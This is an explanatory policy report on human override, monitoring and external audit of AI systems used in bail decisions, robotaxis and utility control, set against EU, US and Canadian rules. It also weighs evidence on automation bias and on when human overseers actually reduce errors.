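# Human Override and External Audit for AI Systems That Can Cost People Their Liberty or Safety

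## The systems, the harms and the three safeguards

When some AI systems make errors, people can lose their liberty or physical safety. These systems include software that helps judges decide who waits for trial in jail, software that operates driverless cars in city traffic, and software that adjusts the pumps and generators that supply public water and electricity. Laws and policy proposals in the European Union and the United States call for three safeguards. A person should be able to overrule or stop the system, someone should monitor its performance while it runs, and a party outside the organisations that build and use it should examine it.

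### Three systems

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that courts in parts of the United States consult after an arrest. It estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence if released before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the American pretrial policy initiative APPR, lists its nine factors, including age at arrest, a pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Each factor carries points, and the totals convert into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, and the judge weighs the result along with everything else in the case.

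The formula can be called AI because researchers drew its factors from records of past cases, though a reader may hesitate because the arithmetic would fit on a sheet of paper. A simple formula can also lead to the wrong person being jailed as easily as a complicated one. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for US federal agencies, similarly states in an April 2025 memorandum that no system is too simple to count as AI, but it excludes software that follows only human-defined rules.

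A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver. Its software uses cameras and other sensors to identify the people and objects around the car, predict how they will move, and steer and brake accordingly. A human elsewhere can send the car advice (remote assistance), but the car still controls the driving. Leaving out the driver is partly a safety decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) recounts that Google's self-driving programme changed its approach after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car handles everything except the hardest moments, when a human has to take over.

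Software in a water plant or on a power grid reads measurements such as pressure, chlorine level or voltage and adjusts equipment in response. It might speed up a pump, close a valve or increase a generator's output. Operators in a control room watch the readings and can take over.

### How the harms differ

| | Bail score | Robotaxi | Grid or plant software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | Minutes to days | Fractions of a second to seconds | Seconds to hours |
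| Can anyone undo it? | Release ends the detention, but the lost days stay lost | Not a death or a serious injury | Supply usually returns; injuries and wrecked equipment may be permanent |
| Can anyone see the error? | Often after a wrongful release, almost never after a wrongful detention | A crash is obvious, though its cause may not be | Only as well as the instruments allow |
| Who suffers? | The defendant, or the victim of a later crime | Passengers and strangers on the road | Anyone the network serves, and the staff |

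The row on visibility needs the most explaining. If the PSA rates a defendant as low-risk, the judge releases them, and they miss their court date, the court's records show the failure. If the score is too high and the judge detains someone who would have turned up, the records show no error, because a person in jail has no chance to show that they would have come back. The PSA's own history has this gap. APPR reports that Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that created the score in 2013, assembled 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, of which researchers could use about half. In the rest, either the person had been detained or the data were incomplete. Better record-keeping would fix incomplete data but would not reveal what a detained person would have done if free.

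The law professor Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI harms as "risks" to manage works best for harms that are easy to count, and tends to hide other harms and the people who suffer them. If that is right, regulators will respond more easily to crashes than to wrongful detentions, regardless of which do more damage. Kaminski also points out that such regulation usually assumes the technology will be used, and seldom compensates the people the technology injures.

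In a plant, the people whose job is to catch an error may not be able to see it. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, involved automation but no AI, though operators in any control room would recognize the problem. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. As Elish describes it, the operators had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had correctly started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

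### What an override can do

An override is a human act that replaces, reverses or halts what a system decided or is doing. It takes two forms. A case override changes one output, as when a judge releases a defendant whom the PSA scored 6. A system stop halts the system, or takes control away from it, for all cases at once, as when a robotaxi company grounds its whole fleet after a crash. The EU's 2024 AI Act provides for both. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard or reverse its output in any situation. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

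A safe state is the condition a system falls back to when someone stops it. For driverless vehicles this is called a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked at the kerb. Stopping other kinds of system can be dangerous. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically near the start of the accident, but the heat that still had to be removed nearly destroyed it. A water plant that halts leaves a town without water, so its safe state may be manual operation or fixed, conservative settings. The fallback for a bail score is for judges to decide without it, although they also make errors.

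Override is one part of human oversight, which includes all the arrangements people use to supervise a running system. In a water plant, oversight would include the operator's training, the alarms, the number of staff on a night shift and the operator's authority to switch to manual control. Article 14 also calls for overseers to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence supports a different decision.

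What a human can do to intervene depends largely on the time available. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a human who acts as a "gate" and one who acts as a "switch". Nothing gets past a gate until the human acts, while a switch lets the human redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. On this account, the bail judge is a gate, since the PSA cannot detain anybody, and an operator watching plant software is a switch.

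A car's emergency braking is over before anyone could correct it, since at 40 miles an hour the car covers about 18 metres every second. Baum and Laux note that a person can still adjust the system's sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. OMB likewise accepts that federal agencies cannot practicably require human approval when an automated safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm, but they must still work out who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

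Engineers routinely set limits in advance. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which work too quickly for humans to supervise, so engineers define strict limits and enforce them in software. According to the paper, this requires designers to formally describe every scenario in which the limits need to apply. That is realistic for a pump but much less so for a city street, so a robotaxi also needs some way for people to intervene afterwards. Stopping the whole fleet protects pedestrians the cars have yet to encounter, but is too late to help someone already in front of a car.

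Having plenty of time does not guarantee that a person exercises independent judgment either. A compulsory signature is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense even when it has become routine. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only to tick a box, and whose design neither enables nor respects that person's independent judgment. Whether a judge who is given a score is in that position is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between courts.

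### Who builds, who uses and who checks

*Article 3* of the AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that sells a scoring tool to courts is a provider, and a court that consults the tool is a deployer. A robotaxi company that writes its own driving software and runs its own fleet is both, so its software reaches public roads without going through a separate customer.

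People use the word "audit" for at least three different activities. One is internal review, in which an organisation checks its own work. Before a federal agency deploys certain AI systems, OMB requires a reviewer who took no part in the development to examine the agency's impact assessment. Any comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB calls this reviewer independent, but the reviewer works for the same agency.

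A customer can also test what it buys. If an agency has no access to a vendor's code, model or data, OMB tells it to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. The second method is weakened by having the vendor test its own product. A customer that has already chosen a product also has reasons to want it to pass.

In an external audit, a party independent of both provider and deployer examines a system against stated criteria. For example, a university team with no stake in the court or the company behind the tool could take court records, recalculate the scores and compare error rates between groups of defendants. The EU's "conformity assessment" is the process of showing that a system meets the legal requirements. It is not necessarily an external audit, because depending on the system, either an outside body or the provider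 itself may carry it out.

### "Critical-risk", "high-risk" and "high-impact"

A "critical-risk system" is any AI system whose errors can take away a fundamental right or cause physical harm. The term is only a description and creates no duties. "High-risk" in the AI Act is a legal category with its own tests and list of uses, some of which have little to do with jail or injury. In July 2026, an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

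The American counterpart is the "high-impact" category, whose rules bind only federal agencies. A memorandum under President Biden had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). OMB's 2025 memorandum replaced them with one. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil liberties, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in bail and pretrial detention, in vehicle movements that could seriously injure people, or in the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. A county court or a private robotaxi firm may run a critical-risk system without being subject to the policy.

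OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), guidance on government recruitment by the head of the federal personnel office, shows why. If an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis, the AI output generally stops being a principal basis for the decision, and the use can leave the high-impact category. If officials merely ratify the output, the use stays in the category, even if the agency's procedures include a review step. Human review can therefore reduce an agency's obligations, which gives the agency a motive to describe superficial review as real review. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), EU data protection law creates a similar incentive, because some of its protections apply only to decisions based "solely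 on automated processing".

### Protection or blame

The main question about these safeguards is whether they reduce harm or mainly shift the blame onto whoever was nominally in charge.

Elish calls the second possibility the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation stays intact. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspaper headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have kept the accident minor "except for human failures", but it also found systemic problems at the plant and called for better design of the interface between operators and machines.

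Elish's more recent case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The legal outcome was unknown when Elish wrote. A prosecutor later found Uber not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

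That outcome fits Elish's account, but Vasquez may still have been at fault. Video showed the driver looking down before the impact, and a phone was reportedly streaming a television programme. Elish claims that people focus on the operators in these cases and less on the designers and managers who had as much control or more, not that the operators did nothing wrong. A few famous accidents also cannot show how often this happens. Elish offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, which gave patients massive overdoses. In that case, the manufacturer's software was blamed. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault, after months of work, by the time the press reported the accidents.

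Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. His argument depends on the empirical claim that people are poor at overseeing algorithms, so it is weaker where overseers catch errors that matter.

Outside examination is open to the same suspicion. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to pilots who misread a recoverable stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot functions correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not malfunctioned. The fatal confusion arose in the interaction between the automation and the crew, which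 no certification covered.

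## Which systems the law covers and who must be able to overrule them

Whether anyone must be able to overrule an AI system depends first on how the law classifies it. The EU's AI Act covers this in more detail than the American or Canadian rules, but lawmakers have postponed the Act's oversight duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Those duties will not apply directly to most driverless vehicles. Narrower rules already apply in the EU, the United States and Canada.

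### Two routes into the high-risk class

Some software that affects people's liberty may not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its inputs how to generate predictions, recommendations or other outputs. A company selling a points-based score like the PSA in Europe could argue that adding up points is not inference. OMB has ruled out that argument for US federal agencies.

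The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, but only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include scoring people suspected of crimes.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. If a company sells a general-purpose system for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the system's intended purpose. Deployers can also take on a provider's duties, as a court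 could if it bought an ordinary text-analysis tool and began using it to predict reoffending.

### The listed uses

Annex III names eight areas, but only the specific uses listed in each are high-risk. The five law enforcement uses are estimating someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, using polygraphs and similar tools, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling people during criminal investigations.

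The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of draft examples, treats reoffending scores as high-risk whether police, probation officers, prisons or criminal courts use them. One example, a score for young people in police detention, is high-risk even though the authorities consider it alongside other information and make every final decision themselves. Software that forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood is outside this entry because it does not score identifiable people, even though police may stop more people in the places it flags.

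A separate entry covers AI that assists judicial authorities. The European Commission gives the example of software that analyses the facts of a case, identifies the applicable law and drafts the judgment. Such software could contribute to a prison sentence without producing a risk score.

AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. Critical infrastructure here covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component to exclude software used solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

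A water company might use software to schedule its pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap. The software is outside the high-risk class if the worst a fault could do is raise the electricity bill, but the exception puts it back in that class if a fault could leave a hospital without water. Someone therefore has to work out what a failure would do before anyone can classify the software, and the provider makes that assessment first.

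### Adding a human does not change the class

A provider can remove a listed use from the high-risk class through what the Commission calls the "filter". To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. The provider decides whether one of these conditions applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system. National authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

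Providers can never use the filter for systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. This rules out reoffending scores, but a provider could use the filter for software that only sorts old convictions and probation reports into a case file. Plant software does not usually evaluate people, so the profiling rule does not stop its provider from trying to use the filter, but a system whose failure endangers lives would be hard to describe as performing a narrow procedural task.

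Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class either, whether the reviewer has no power to overturn the output or is a judge who often does so. The European Commission states in the draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. At most, a provider can point to the human's role as evidence that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory.

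Under US federal policy, independent human review can take a use out of the high-impact category, so someone has to check that the review is real. The EU approach leaves that question out of classification and deals with the quality of oversight afterwards.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 and published the draft on 19 May. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

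### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans marketing or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. This ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

The ban does not cover most reoffending scores. In its draft examples, the European Commission reasons that "verifiable facts" connect a detained or convicted person to a crime, so an assessment of that person does not rest on profiling alone. The examples include people in custody who are only suspects. Police would probably break the law if they scored everyone in a town for future violence using age and personal history, but using the same formula on a resident they had just arrested could be legal.

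An arrest is a reason to treat someone differently from their neighbours, because a court must decide whether to release them. But the arrest is evidence about one alleged offence, and it does not make the forecast of other offences more accurate. The ban therefore limits whom the authorities may score, while the high-risk rules govern the quality of permitted scores.

### Why driverless vehicles are mostly outside

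The AI Act's articles on human oversight (Article 14) and deployers' duties (Article 26) do not apply to a robotaxi's driving software, even if it qualifies as high-risk through the product route. The software seems to fit that route because EU vehicle law uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before its manufacturer can sell it. But Annex I divides product laws into two sections, and vehicle type-approval law is in Section B. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the Act applies only its classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some of its closing articles.

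The law is arranged this way because vehicles and aircraft already have their own regulators and approval procedures. Lawmakers expect those sectors' laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". That would bring in Article 14 but not Article 26, so the AI Act still would not oblige a robotaxi company to give its human overseers training and authority. Vehicle law would have to impose that duty separately.

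The July 2026 amendment also moved machinery into Section B. Oversight requirements for AI safety components in industrial machines will now come from machinery law, under rules that the Commission must write and that must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4) in the European Commission's text, overseers must be able to understand the system well enough to notice and deal with problems while it runs, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override a single output, and stop the system.

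Someone with the power to override a system may not know enough to use it well. To decide whether to ignore a risk score of 6, a judge needs to know how often people with that score miss court. A water plant operator needs to know the software's limits and have a way to stop it without cutting off the water.

The wording gives providers considerable discretion. They must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and they may build the safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias but sets no test of whether they resist it, so a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

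Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can lift it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the users most likely to detain someone because of a false match.

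### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because even the best-designed override is useless to a night operator who needs a manager's permission to use it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions but can decide how to organise its staff.

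Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs. Public authorities that are required to register their use of a high-risk system may not use it if it is missing from the EU database.

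If the system's design prevents the overseers from overruling it, the provider has failed to meet a requirement for putting it on the market, and regulators can order corrections or a withdrawal. If their employer, the deployer, gave them no authority to overrule it, the deployer is in breach. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for these breaches, but each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a court or police force might face no fine. The Act also does not automatically cancel a detention order just because the judge had inadequate oversight of the score.

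### New dates and systems already in use

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. Nine days before that date, the European Parliament and Council published their amendment, which postponed the start to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the start for AI covered by the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply, and some may never have to. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A court could legally use an older reoffending score without these safeguards until then, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October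 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028.

The exemption applies to a whole type and model. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. The table shows how this works for systems that are high-risk under the Act.

| System | First sale or use | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score for courts | 2025 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly after the duties begin |
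| Reoffending score for courts | January 2028 | From the start |
| Safety software for a private electricity grid | November 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| The same grid software, installed at another company in 2032 | November 2027 | Only after a significant design change |

Postponing the duties also moved the cut-off for this exemption. Grid software that first came into use in early 2027 would have been subject to the duties under the original timetable, but now its provider can avoid them indefinitely by leaving the design unchanged. A provider of safety software might therefore put off a major improvement to keep the exemption. The exemption is worth most for products that stay in use for many years without a redesign.

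### The dispute over the delay

The main argument for postponement is that the system for complying was not ready. The technical standards that would turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into specific requirements were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause. It adds that the Commission's delay in delivering the guidelines helped speed the amendment through.

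There is a serious argument for delaying Article 14. A provider that must guess what effective oversight means may have to redesign its product twice, and without a functioning regulator nobody would enforce the rule anyway.

The case for delay is much weaker for Article 26, which covers deployers. A court can train its staff, give someone the authority to disregard a score, or stop using a system that looks dangerous without a technical standard. Lawmakers could have kept those duties on the original timetable, but they postponed the provider and deployer duties together.

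Any harm from the delay falls on people whom these systems affect in the meantime. The amendment's preamble describes its wider aim as simplifying compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with a 16-month gap for new systems and an exemption for some old ones that could last indefinitely, though it may be true of the rules once they apply. How much harm this will cause depends on whether the postponed duties would have worked.

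### Rules that already apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator or sue, and the regulator can impose a fine.

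Unlike the AI Act, which gives powers to the person supervising a system, Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision can fall outside it if a human formally makes it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

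A separate law, Directive 2016/680, generally covers police and criminal courts and has a similar rule for solely automated decisions. It is unclear how far the SCHUFA reasoning would help a defendant whose judge relied heavily on a score. Neither law deals with stopping a vehicle or a power plant.

In the United States, OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight of high-impact AI, train the people who operate it and, where practicable, include a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must safely discontinue any use that does not comply.

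That consequence is clearer than any Article 14 attaches to a failed override. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, and states can fill some of the gaps, as Montana has begun to do with a law on AI-controlled infrastructure.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are more serious. A department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to Level IV for those with irreversible, perpetual effects. The system can make the decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV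 people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision.

Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. If a department breaks these rules, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, can impose administrative consequences, but the directive does not automatically reverse the decision. Grading systems by impact reserves human attention for the decisions that can do the most damage, but it relies on each department to describe the impact of its own system accurately.

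## What an override needs in order to work

The postponed duties are based on the assumption that a person who can overrule a system will do so when it errs. An override works only if that person notices the error, understands it, decides to intervene, has the authority to do so, and acts before the harm occurs. The system must then reach a safe state.

### Six steps and the traces they leave

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) names four things an overseer must have: causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy), self-control (the ability to choose that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk,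 deciding and intervening. Splitting the process into steps makes it easier to see where a particular override broke down.

| Step | A typical failure | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The overseer approves a wrong output without seeing anything odd | An approval that looks like any other, perhaps after a very short review |
| Understand | The overseer sees a warning but misreads it | An intervention that makes matters worse, or colleagues who disagree about the same case |
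| Decide | The overseer has doubts but goes along with the output | A query or a note of doubt, followed by acceptance |
| Have authority | The overseer needs someone's permission | A request that is pending or refused, or an override that a manager later reverses |
| Act in time | The command arrives after the harm | Time stamps in the wrong order |
| Reach a safe state | The stop button is dead, or the system halts somewhere dangerous | A logged command with no effect, or damage that starts after the stop |

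Failures to notice an error are the hardest to find afterwards, because the log records the same review and approval as it would for a correct output. Short review times are a reason to look closer, but an experienced reviewer may also decide an easy case quickly.

Sometimes the information the overseer needs is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on software that carries out multi-step tasks, argues that people cannot reliably catch such a system's errors by reviewing only its outputs. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking an agent that operates a computer missed small but consequential errors even when the display listed all of its steps. Overseers can also get bored. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful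 that a normal person's mind wanders.

Someone who knows that a system can be wrong may still miss a particular error. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA in which doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnosed written cases with AI help. Systematically biased AI made them less accurate, and images meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not restore their accuracy.

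The later steps depend more on the organisation and the equipment. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. A working control can also take too long, as when communication delays slow a remote operator's response to a driverless car. Drills can reveal these faults before an emergency.

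### When overruling reduces errors

Even if all six steps work, overrides can do harm, because people also overrule correct outputs. Three numbers determine the balance:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the overseer corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrules.

Without overrides, the error rate is *e*. With them, it is *e* × (1 − *d*), the errors that remain, plus (1 − *e*) × *f*, the errors that the overseer adds. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if:

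*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Overrides reduce errors only if more of them fix an error than create one. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The overseer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 54 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 60 original errors and adds 54 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 114.

This gets harder as the system improves. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, *d* must be more than 9 times *f*, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 99 times. An overseer who improves a mediocre system's results could therefore make a good system's results worse.

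The condition assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm, which is often untrue. If a needless shutdown reduces a water plant's pressure for an hour and a missed fault could poison a town, it is reasonable to accept 54 needless shutdowns to catch 40 faults. To allow for this, one can multiply each side of the inequality by the harm done by the error it counts. In the example, overrides do more good than harm once a corrected error would have done more than 1.35 times as much harm as an added one. The formula doesn't supply these weights, so for bail someone has to decide how harmful a wrongful detention is compared with a missed court date or a new crime.

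Telling overseers to be more sceptical may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check other AI systems, uses a distinction from signal detection theory that also applies to people. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem they require before rejecting an output. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs.

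The standard version of that theory assumes that the evidence for flawed and sound outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if the overseer in the invented example became suspicious enough to catch 60 errors instead of 40, with no gain in sensitivity, they would also wrongly overrule about 130 correct outputs, and the total would rise to about 170 errors. A more trusting overseer with the same sensitivity might catch only 20 errors but wrongly overrule about 15 correct outputs, for a total of about 95. That is slightly better than having no overseer, but it would be a poor choice if missed errors were the dangerous kind.

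### What the evidence shows about human overseers

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from research on how people use algorithmic advice that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. According to Wilson and colleagues, he calls the belief that they can "an uninterrogated assumption".

His review challenges the evidence behind these policies but does not measure how often overseers fail in any given agency. Sterz and colleagues consider the wider research mixed and cite studies in which operators found errors made by automated systems.

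*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, provides the broadest numerical evidence. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a judge does with a risk score.

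The meta-analysis expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

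Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate at both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Involving a person raised errors from 27 to 31 per 100 hotel reviews, compared with letting the AI decide alone, but cut them from 27 to 10 per 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are most useful as a check on an AI when they could do the task well themselves.

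The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A court deciding whether to adopt a bail score wants to know whether judges do better with it than without it, and the average result across these experiments is encouraging. A water company deciding whether to let operators overrule its software needs to compare operators and software together with the software alone, and there the average is discouraging. Neither average can predict the result in a particular court or plant, because the experiments varied widely.

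The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on AI that generates text or images. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the effects allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the results apply more to software that drafts judgments than to points-based bail scores.

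### Two experiments on automation bias

Averages do not show how often people accept a particular wrong answer. According to one figure cited in the legal debate, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this as the kind of failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

In a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, in a randomised order and 14 days apart. With AI, they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had answered correctly without it.

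The percentage describes only the errors that remained, so it could be high even if the AI helped a great deal. The AI led clinicians from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of all readings and from a wrong answer to a right one in 10.4%. The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%.

The published breakdown also shows that human involvement easily met the net-benefit condition, despite the automation bias. The AI alone was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those, and a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of the readings where the AI was right, which brought the final error rate down to 3.6%.

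But when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician gave a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers had warned the clinicians about unreliable outputs and shown them examples of AI errors. Yet in later interviews with 20 of them, all denied that the AI had misled them. Asking overseers whether they are aware of automation bias is therefore a poor way to find out whether they resist it.

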